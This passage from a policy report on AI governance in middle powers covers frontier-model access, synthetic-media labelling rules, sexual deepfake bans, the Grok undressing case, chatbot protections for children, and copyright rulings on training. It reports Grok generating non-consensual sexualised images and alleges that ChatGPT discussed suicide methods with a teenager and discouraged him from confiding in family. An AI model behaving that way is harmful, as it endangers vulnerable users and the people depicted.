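Leicht also warns that advocates in middle powers may lose credibility on problems their governments could address if they push to restrain frontier models. A middle power has limited influence over Washington, and advocates who want to use it for this purpose may seem to put a global cause ahead of their own country.

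Leicht wants these governments to concentrate on how AI affects their own countries. They could build defences against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, which would help whoever made the model. They also need plans for economic disruption. The United States could tax its AI companies and support workers who lose their jobs, but another country may lose the jobs while the profits go to California.

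Schwab and colleagues reply that most middle powers have already made much of this change. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 concern what people do with AI and only 24 what a system can do. Most other rules also apply to deployers, platforms, public purchasers or supervised businesses. They consider these often deliberate choices, not failed attempts to regulate developers.

They disagree with Leicht about what remains possible. Many governments already test AI, so they could attach legal consequences to the results without first negotiating a treaty, for example by refusing to buy a system that fails. If several large economies required the same evidence from suppliers, developers would have more reason to provide it.

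The study cannot show whether a developer would obey stronger rules, the question at the centre of Leicht's objection. The AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are some evidence against him, though the Commission has not yet imposed a fine or ordered a change to a model. South Korea and Brazil have smaller markets than the EU, so they cannot assume developers would treat them the same way.

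Purchasing rules avoid part of this problem, because a government can decide what to buy without special authority over foreign companies. Leicht supports asking every supplier for the same evidence but warns against favouring domestic companies, which could leave public services with worse technology. Schwab and colleagues found no rule in their sample that favours domestic suppliers.

### When access matters more than restraint

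Many governments are more immediately worried about losing access to advanced AI than about failing to restrain it. In August, South Korea's AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, cited the June order against Anthropic's models as evidence that US export controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

South Korea is responding partly by trying to build its own model. The government has proposed spending 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) next year on a frontier AI programme, including 3.85 trillion won for more computing capacity, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. In an interview with Reed, Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier models. That averages $125 billion a year, about 36 times the Korean proposal.

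Most countries will have to secure access to models built abroad. Forethought, a research organisation, says this is the most important thing middle powers can do to keep their economic and military strength, and that they should insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

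Poorer countries have less to bargain with. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht hopes for an alliance in which each country contributes what it does best. Reed points out that this is easier for Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands than for most others. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that many governments care more about affordable computing, skills and models that work in local languages than about the risks their study measures.

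Poorer countries have a case for putting access to AI ahead of regulating it, because they may gain a great deal from its use in schools, clinics and small businesses, while their own rules would do little to make frontier models safer. Strict rules could also lead a developer to skip a small market. Such a government might reasonably assign its few experts to getting useful systems into public services.

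Poorer countries have fewer resources to recover when AI systems built abroad fail. Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with some of the most demanding duties in the study, so their governments evidently regard safety as a concern for poorer countries too. If those bills pass, the governments will have to weigh the benefits of each duty against the chance that developers stay away.

Rules on how models are used create less conflict. Kenya could penalise the advertising agency that published the German woman's face without giving the American developer much reason to leave. It could also require a supplier to show that a medical chatbot works in Swahili before public hospitals buy it. Brookings similarly recommends that middle powers pool the capabilities that need scale while keeping control over applications and deployment. None of this would protect a Kenyan hospital from another sudden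 American export order, so the hospital would still need a second supplier or a way to work without the system.

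## Social harms from synthetic media and chatbots

Many use-level rules deal with synthetic media, meaning realistic images, video and sound made with AI. Others deal with chatbots that may harm children or people in distress. The mildest rule for synthetic media requires a label.

### How labels work and where they disappear

The simplest label is one that people can see or hear. Snapchat overlays a small ghost icon on images its AI generates, and Meta puts a visible mark on photorealistic ones, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). Anyone can crop out or cover these marks.

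Metadata, the information stored in a file alongside the picture, can hold a more detailed label. The main international standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. Under this standard, the generator attaches a record of how it made the file, along with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. It then signs the record with a cryptographic key. A viewer's software can check the signature to see who issued the record, and recompute the hash to see whether the file has changed since. Neither check can establish whether what the picture depicts is true.

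A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when a file loses its metadata. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a watermark is a faint pattern across the pixels in an image, a pattern in the sound waves in audio, and a slight bias towards certain words in text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, rates Google's SynthID watermark for images at above 99% against common edits, but describes one text watermark as fragile under paraphrasing. It also warns that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker who knows how the scheme works.

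If a file has no mark, a platform can run a detector, software trained to recognise AI-made content. Detectors have limited success and can mislabel genuine work, so a photographer whose picture is wrongly labelled as AI needs a way to object. TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube do not let users remove AI labels themselves, and only one of the three offers an appeal, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies.

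A label on synthetic media can fail to reach the viewer for several reasons. Some generators never add one, and people who run a downloaded model can often switch the marking off. Social media platforms routinely strip metadata when users upload files. A platform may also read the metadata without showing viewers a label.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) tested this process on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X. The researchers recorded which marks each AI-made file contained, uploaded the files, and checked for labels 24 hours later. A video from Google's Gemini had signed metadata, a SynthID watermark and a visible mark. An image from Grok had only signed metadata, so a platform that stripped the metadata would remove the image's only mark.

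In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora generator, with its C2PA metadata, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was AI-made, and it put the notice in the description. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found nine platforms, including Instagram and TikTok, whose policies mention looking for marks such as C2PA metadata. The Post tested only one video, but the result suggests that viewers see fewer labels than written policies imply.

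### Labelling rules in the EU, China and India

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the output. It also requires deployers to tell people when they publish a deepfake, which is an AI-made or altered image, video or recording that could pass as genuine. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that content that was already in circulation needs no mark, although the Commission recommends adding one where feasible.

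Breaches of the labelling duties carry the same maximum fine as breaches of the rules for model developers, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities enforce these duties, except for systems that the AI Office supervises.

A voluntary EU code explains how to comply with transparency rules for AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as providers and Lufthansa and Getty Images as deployers (CADE, *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, 2026). Signatories agree to use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata and invisible watermarks (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). If a platform discards one layer, another may survive.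 In return, the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code.

In the four-country example, the Brazilian start-up would have to mark the pictures its image editor makes, and the Kenyan agency would have to label the advertisement if it ran in Germany. A notice would appear beside the German woman's false portrait, but Article 50 gives her no right to have the portrait removed. The article also would not require a label from a private person who posted the same picture for fun, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

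China's rules extend beyond the services that generate content to the platforms that distribute it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content among China's attempts to reduce misuse. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the service. Platforms must check for the hidden label and show a notice if they find one. If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content AI-made, the platform marks it as possibly synthetic. If the platform itself detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected synthetic.

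India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, attach a permanent identifier. The largest social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. The government dropped a proposal that the label cover at least 10% of an image. It also gave intermediaries three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order.

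| | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Mark inside the file | Required, in any effective machine-readable form | Required, in metadata | Required where feasible |
| Notice that people can see or hear | From deployers, for deepfakes and some text | From services and platforms | From services and platforms |
| Platform must check uploads | Not under Article 50 | Yes | Yes, for the largest platforms |

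China and India deal better with the loss of labels, because they give duties to the platforms where labels are often lost. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) partly covers this gap by listing deepfake labelling among the measures very large platforms can take against the risks they create. A company could comply fully with Article 50 of the AI Act and still have its marks disappear on a platform that chose other measures.

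Stricter rules for platforms also draw stronger objections. India's three-hour deadline gives platforms little time to distinguish a lawful parody from an unlawful fake, and deleting both is safer for the company. The EU tries to protect parody and other creative work by letting artists and satirists disclose AI use in a way that does not spoil it. Hidden labels also raise a privacy concern, since an identifier that traces a video to a service may help the authorities trace it to a person. In China, a user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the service must then keep records about that user for at least six months.

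### Rules on sexual deepfakes

Labelling a sexual deepfake does little for the victim, who is humiliated even if every viewer knows the picture is false. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, counted 181 "nudification" sites, which remove the clothes from people in photographs. 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reports that these sites averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026.

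The EU responded with a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. Companies may not offer an AI system in the EU that is intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Examples in the law's preamble include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on reports of misuse.

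People who use AI systems break the ban only if they intend to make the prohibited material. Accidental output and ordinary use of a badly protected tool do not count. The preamble also excludes cartoons, medical images and realistic pictures that show neither uncovered intimate parts nor sexual activity. The ban would therefore often not protect adults whom an AI system depicts in a bikini. The law defines child abuse material separately, and that definition includes wholly synthetic images.

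The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% of turnover for labelling breaches. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court. On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Regulators may find it easier to act against app stores and search engines than against the app makers, many of which operate outside the EU.

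Some critics think the law puts too much of the burden of proof on victims. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objects that it protects only people who can show that the image identifies them. The researcher Silvia Semenzin would make anyone who creates or shares an image prove that the person in it consented. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) quotes both critics and a warning that many national authorities may lack the powers to enforce the ban.

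Another concern is the liability of developers who publish their models openly. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued during the negotiations that a provider who takes proper precautions should not be liable when someone else defeats them. The final text partly addresses this by requiring safeguards to be judged according to how the provider released the system, including as open source. It also describes the ban as a justified limit on free expression because the ban covers only realistic depictions and requires only reasonable measures.

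Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make such images harder to produce and to force large companies to think more about protection (Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). That seems a realistic measure of success, because the ban can change what a mainstream chatbot does for hundreds of millions of users but will not remove software already on private computers.

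The United States acts mainly after publication. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, or to threaten to do so. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the Act gives the person who posted the material no chance to respond before removal, so people could use false complaints to take down lawful images or journalism.

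The EU and US laws complement each other fairly well. Victims need a fast removal procedure whatever tool the abuser used, but only a rule on tools can reduce the number of images they have to find and report.

Several other countries have added criminal penalties. In 2024, South Korea made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, as well as to make them. In December 2025, the British government announced plans to criminalise creating and distributing nudification tools (Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'*).

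Regulators have also had some success with older laws. After an official warning from Australia's eSafety commissioner, a British company withdrew three of the world's most widely used nudification services from Australia, where they had been getting about 100,000 visits a month. The services remained available in other countries. The commissioner also warned Hugging Face, which reportedly changed its terms of service. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom fined the operator of another nudification site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* describes all three actions.

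### One event, several regulators

The Grok case shows how differently these powers apply to the same event. In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The practice spread after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

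X first restricted the feature on 8 January, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. No British or EU regulator had yet opened a formal investigation, so public pressure and the threat of penalties probably had more effect than any completed legal procedure.

Ofcom moved quickly at first, contacting X on 5 January, demanding an explanation by 9 January, and opening an investigation on 12 January. Among other things, it investigated whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block a site (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

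Parliament had designed the Act around material that users post, and the rules were unclear about what happens when the platform's own software makes the image (City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*). Ofcom had still not resolved the inquiry in mid-October, when it warned X about its handling of hate and terrorist content (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

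The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026 and opened an investigation on 26 January. It relied on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create (Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). This duty covers the design of the service as well as what users post, so it avoids the British difficulty.

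Vergnolle found serious gaps in X's risk assessments. X has published three annual risk reports and did not assess Grok in any of them. In one, it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, almost a year after the images appeared.

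Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok within about two days of X's first restrictions and restoring access only after X offered further safeguards. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI in mid-January and ordered the company two days later to stop producing the material.

Even a state with no AI industry can block a service quickly, but blocking also cuts off every lawful user. Sarah Rogers, a US State Department official, compared a possible British ban on X to Russian censorship, and Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor. The comparison to Russia is weak for a tool that was producing images of child abuse, but stronger for blocking a whole social network because of one feature. The slower procedures in London and Brussels give a company a hearing and could produce rulings that also apply to its competitors, but a ruling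 a year later comes too late for the people in the images.

Vergnolle asks whether the EU needs new prohibitions or should first enforce its existing laws. The case supports her doubts about enforcement, since the DSA already covered X and the Commission has yet to decide. The new ban does have a practical advantage, because the Commission can test whether a chatbot digitally undresses people on request and whether the provider had reasonable safeguards. Under the DSA, it must show that X managed its risks badly. The AI Office would handle a case against Grok under the ban because Grok is built into a very large platform.

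### Chatbots, children and people in distress

Harm from a chatbot may build up over months of private conversation, and there may be no image to report or remove. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires chatbots to tell users they are dealing with AI. This helps people who might mistake a program for a person, but many people who grow attached to a chatbot already know what it is.

California has written more specific duties. Its Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service. The operator must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who raise these subjects to a crisis line, and it must publish this procedure. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must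 also:

- tell the child that the chatbot is AI;
- remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the child to engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services.

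The extra duties depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, so a company that never asks may escape them. From 2027, a separate California law partly addresses this by requiring operating systems and app stores to collect a user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to apps. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred operators from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban for minors. The veto reflects a difficulty with such rules, because no developer can promise that a chatbot will never say something harmful.

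China's approach involves companies more deeply in users' lives. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration published draft measures for services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. Operators would have to watch for signs of dependence and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user talked about suicide, a human employee would have to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Children would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. Services with at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment. China has since put rules for such services into force.

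Canada has proposed regulations on chatbots as part of domestic legislation. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to that legislation when reporters asked whether Canada was leading international efforts on AI safety (Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says*).

American courts are dealing with the same problem through claims for damages. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI after his death by suicide. They said that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied in court that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then continue a dangerous conversation, which a law that counts only referrals would not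 address.

In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also pressed OpenAI, writing that its safeguards had not worked and that they expected better protection for young users. That month OpenAI introduced parental controls. It also said it would estimate users' ages and try to contact the parents of a child who appeared to be thinking of suicide, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and the danger was imminent.

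These protections reduce users' privacy. To notice that someone is in distress, a company must analyse some of their most personal conversations, and people who fear that the company will alert their parents or the police may stop talking about their problems. Age checks can require adults to hand over identity documents or a scan of their face. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a supplier had exposed identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted for age-related appeals. An app store that passes on only a user's age bracket creates less risk than every chatbot company collecting documents, though a child can still use a parent's account.

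Companies have also claimed that limits on chatbots restrict free speech. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, made this argument in a Florida case over another teenager's death. In May 2025, a federal judge declined at that stage to accept that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. The companies later settled with the family, so the question remains open. Requirements to provide crisis information or breaks seem easier to defend than rules on which opinions a chatbot may express.

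### What states already share

States have the strongest common basis for acting against child sexual abuse material. An Optional Protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges its parties, including China, India and the United States, to criminalise producing and distributing it. Its definition includes "any representation, by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated sexual activity. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime also covers realistic images and lets police in one member country ask another to preserve and hand over electronic evidence.

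Even for child sexual abuse material, countries' definitions do not match completely. Parties to the Budapest Convention may opt out of its provision on realistic images. In the United States, a 2002 Supreme Court decision protects some wholly computer-generated images that involve no real child, although obscenity law can still apply to them. A German prosecutor may therefore ask for American help with an image that is harder to prosecute in the United States.

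Adults have less protection. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect, requires states to criminalise sharing intimate images without consent. But it defines such an image as a recording of something that was private at the time. A deepfake doesn't record a private moment, so a state could ratify the treaty without criminalising sexual deepfakes of adults.

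C2PA gives companies in many countries a common format for labels and a way to check each other's signatures. But it is a private standard, and no treaty requires platforms to preserve or display its records. China has its own mandatory national standard for hidden labels, so a platform abroad that looks only for C2PA records could miss a label that a Chinese service had correctly added.

States share almost no equivalent rules or institutions for chatbots. They have not agreed on what a companion chatbot is, at what age extra protection should end, or what a service must do when a user mentions suicide. Regulators also have no dedicated channel for warning one another that a chatbot is encouraging self-harm. If Canadian officials found such a fault in an American chatbot, they could tell the company and publish their findings, but a regulator in Kenya might learn of it only from the news.

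## Economic harms to creators, workers and competition

A developer can train a model on a novel without asking the author, and the model may then write stories that compete with the novel. Copyright is the main law against this, and most countries have long shared some basic copyright rules through the Berne Convention, an 1886 treaty that now has more than 180 member countries. Each member must protect works from other members as it protects its own, without requiring registration, and must protect most works for at least 50 years after the author's death.

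*Article 9* of the Convention gives authors the exclusive right to authorise copying "in any manner or form". A country may make exceptions, but they must pass what lawyers call the three-step test:

- the exception covers only "certain special cases";
- it does not conflict with normal exploitation of the work, such as selling or licensing it;
- it does not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests.

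Later treaties adopted the test and extended it to other rights, according to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. One of these treaties, the World Trade Organization's TRIPS Agreement, lets a government bring a case against another country's exception. In 2000, a WTO panel ruled against an American exception that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. The United States paid compensation for three years but kept the exception. Since 2019, the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

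Copyright matters for training because developers usually have to copy works into a dataset, then format and process them (Verfassungsblog, 2025). None of these treaties specifies whether copying for machine analysis is a "special case", so countries have reached different answers.

### One novel in four legal systems

Suppose a Kenyan novelist sells a book around the world, and developers in several countries want to train language models on it.

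A 2019 EU directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large amounts of material. A novelist can opt out, for example through a machine-readable notice on the publisher's website. A commercial developer would then need a licence to copy the book for this purpose. The opt-out is less useful if the developer's software finds the book on another site without a notice.

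Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let developers copy works, even for commercial purposes, if they do not intend anyone to enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in them. Data analysis usually qualifies, and copyright owners cannot opt out. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, a condition that resembles the last part of the Berne test. Official guidance from 2024 also excludes training meant to make a model reproduce an author's expression. A Japanese developer could probably include the novel in a general training set, but not use it to build a tool for reproducing its passages.

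The United States has no specific copyright rule on AI training. Courts decide whether copying is "fair use" by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Judges often focus on the purpose and the market effect, according to Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026). A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose. A developer may learn only after a lawsuit whether it needed permission to copy the works.

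In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and would pay part of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute royalties to creators.

| System | Can a developer train on a lawfully obtained copy? | Can the novelist refuse? | Does the novelist get paid for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Generally, unless the novelist has opted out | Yes | Only under a licence |
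| Japan | Usually | No, unless the exception does not apply | Not if the exception applies |
| United States | Two trial judges have allowed it, but the law is unsettled | Not if it is fair use | Not if it is fair use |
| India's proposal | Yes | No | Yes |

A compulsory licence would save developers from negotiating with millions of authors, and would pay authors who have little bargaining power. But someone would have to set the price and decide how much one novel contributed to a model trained on a large part of the internet. Authors would also lose the right to refuse, which may matter more than the money to those who object to AI.

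### American rulings on training

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use. In his summary, quoted by Sookman (2025), he also approved of scanning books that Anthropic had bought in print, but held that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). The amount per book is before fees and costs. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the settlement covers only conduct up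 to 25 August 2025 and excludes the models' output.

The settlement compensates authors for piracy, so it gives them no continuing income from training. Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could legally have bought and scanned the same books. At $20 each, one copy of every book would have cost less than $10 million, plus scanning.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he was more sympathetic to authors. Meta won because the 13 authors had given no meaningful evidence that its Llama models would flood the market for their books. But Chhabria wrote that copying books to train such models would often be illegal and that companies would generally have to pay. An author with good evidence of lost sales might win before the same judge.

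On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit issued the first federal appellate decision on AI training. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on 2,243 case summaries, called headnotes, from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, a rival service, and the court ruled that this was not fair use. ROSS could have used the freely available court opinions instead, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying", as quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*.

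The court also counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Alsup and Chhabria had rejected that kind of harm. Chhabria objected that the argument is circular, because a developer owes no licence fee if the copying is lawful, so the missing fee cannot help prove the copying unlawful. To reconcile the rulings, Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that evidence of a licensing market may matter only when a court has found that the training was not transformative.

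The decision has limited value for the novelist because ROSS's product returned passages from existing court opinions and could not write new text. The court expressly distinguished it from generative AI, as Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains.

A more relevant ruling may come from New York, where OpenAI asked a court in September to find that its training was fair use. The Justice Department supported OpenAI and Microsoft against The New York Times, arguing that limits on training could help foreign rivals, according to Curry's *EU Court Adviser Outlines Copyright Risks for Google Gemini*. This is a serious industrial policy argument, but it does little to show whether the newspaper lost readers or licence fees.

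### Is a trained model a copy?

If a model contains copies of its training data, a developer may infringe copyright wherever it stores or offers the model, even if it trained the model elsewhere. Courts in Munich and London disagreed, within a week of each other, on whether models contain such copies.

On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of song lyrics almost word for word when users simply asked for them. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court held that a model can contain a copy even if it stores the lyrics as numerical probabilities. The EU exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because the judges thought it covered temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model (Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*).

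OpenAI has appealed. It argues that its models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that anyone can simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026).

The High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI* on 4 November. Getty, a picture agency, argued that Stability's image model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the United Kingdom. The judge rejected this argument because the model had never contained or stored a copy of Getty's pictures, as Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* explains.

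Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures for training. But its witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers outside the UK, and Getty dropped its claim about the training, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. Getty took its case about the model itself to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but Pinsent Masons, in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, expects the appeal to leave other issues open.

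Differences in the evidence may explain part of the disagreement. GEMA could show that the model produced nearly complete lyrics. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and a famous song's lyrics appear on many websites. The Munich approach may therefore protect hit songs better than obscure novels.

GEMA won a second case in Munich on 31 July 2026, against the American music generator Suno. The company had copied songs such as "Daddy Cool" from YouTube by getting around the site's copy protection. GEMA needed between four and 176 prompts per song to generate tracks resembling the originals, but the prompts gave only the lyrics, title and musical style, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026). The court therefore held Suno responsible for the resemblance.

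Suno had trained its models in the United States, so the German judges applied American fair-use law to the training. They considered the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* cases different because Suno's output closely resembled the originals and competed with them. They also rejected the idea that meeting the AI Act's transparency duties excuses copyright infringement.

Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that the court ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training even in the United States. GEMA would probably need an American court to enforce that order, but Suno has a stronger reason to obey the orders about its German service.

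The Suno ruling is not final, and Suno says it misrepresents both the technology and US law (Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*). The German rule that let the judges hear the claim about training in the United States applies only to collecting societies, so the Kenyan novelist could not use it alone. GEMA's general counsel has asked European legislators to help stop AI companies from moving to countries with weak copyright protection.

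### Chatbot answers and the EU Court of Justice

The EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on generative AI and copyright by early December 2026, but one of its advisers had given an opinion in its first case on the subject. In that case, the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot. Gemini can look up news articles when a user asks a question, so it can reuse articles it was not trained on.

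Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised on 3 November that reporting an article's facts does not infringe the publisher's rights. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, a chatbot may infringe those rights if it gets around a paywall or another effective technical barrier, or if it reuses so much of the article's wording that people no longer need to read the original. The provider would be responsible if the infringement was part of its business model or if it had not taken suitable steps to prevent it.

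Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. But he thought the EU's exception generally allowed training on works that developers could lawfully access and whose rightsholders hadn't opted out. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) notes that Szpunar thought exceptional cases might still fail the three-step test. His opinion isn't binding, but the court follows most such opinions.

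Publishers object that they often cannot prove a developer used their work. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) argues that a lack of evidence does not mean the work was not used. The AI Office's requests for training-data summaries may help a little, but a summary that lists large collections will rarely identify a single article or novel.

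The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, warns that a hasty ruling could push Europe towards a licensing economy and deprive it of some of the benefits of AI. Licences would favour developers that can afford them and publishers with large catalogues. For example, few start-ups could afford a settlement like *Bartz*, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

### Laws on AI and jobs

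Workers have no equivalent of the Berne Convention. The closest is Convention 158 of the International Labour Organization, which requires employers to have a valid reason for dismissing a worker, but a company's operational needs can count as one. Only about 35 countries have ratified the convention, and the United States, China and Germany are not among them.

Several American states have passed or adopted measures specifically about AI and employment. Most require disclosure.

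| State | Employer's duty | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| New York | State on mass-layoff notices whether automation was a reason, and name the technology | March 2025 |
| California, SB 951 | Give details in layoff notices if AI or automation was a substantial cause | 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 947 | Have a person check an automated system's output before relying mainly on it to discipline or dismiss someone | 1 July 2027 |
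| Connecticut | Notify workers and applicants before using software that significantly influences employment decisions | 1 October 2027 |

New York's experience shows the weakness of relying on employers to report whether AI caused layoffs. By June 2025, no employer had named AI as a cause (Shibu, 2025, *Is AI the Reason for Your Layoff?*). Employers may not have been replacing people with AI, or they may have preferred not to admit it.

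California will require employers to give more detail by listing the number of jobs lost to automation, the tasks involved and the kind of technology, according to National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures*. The state will publish quarterly totals. The rules apply only to establishments that have employed at least 75 people, and the fine for failing to give notice is at most $500 a day.

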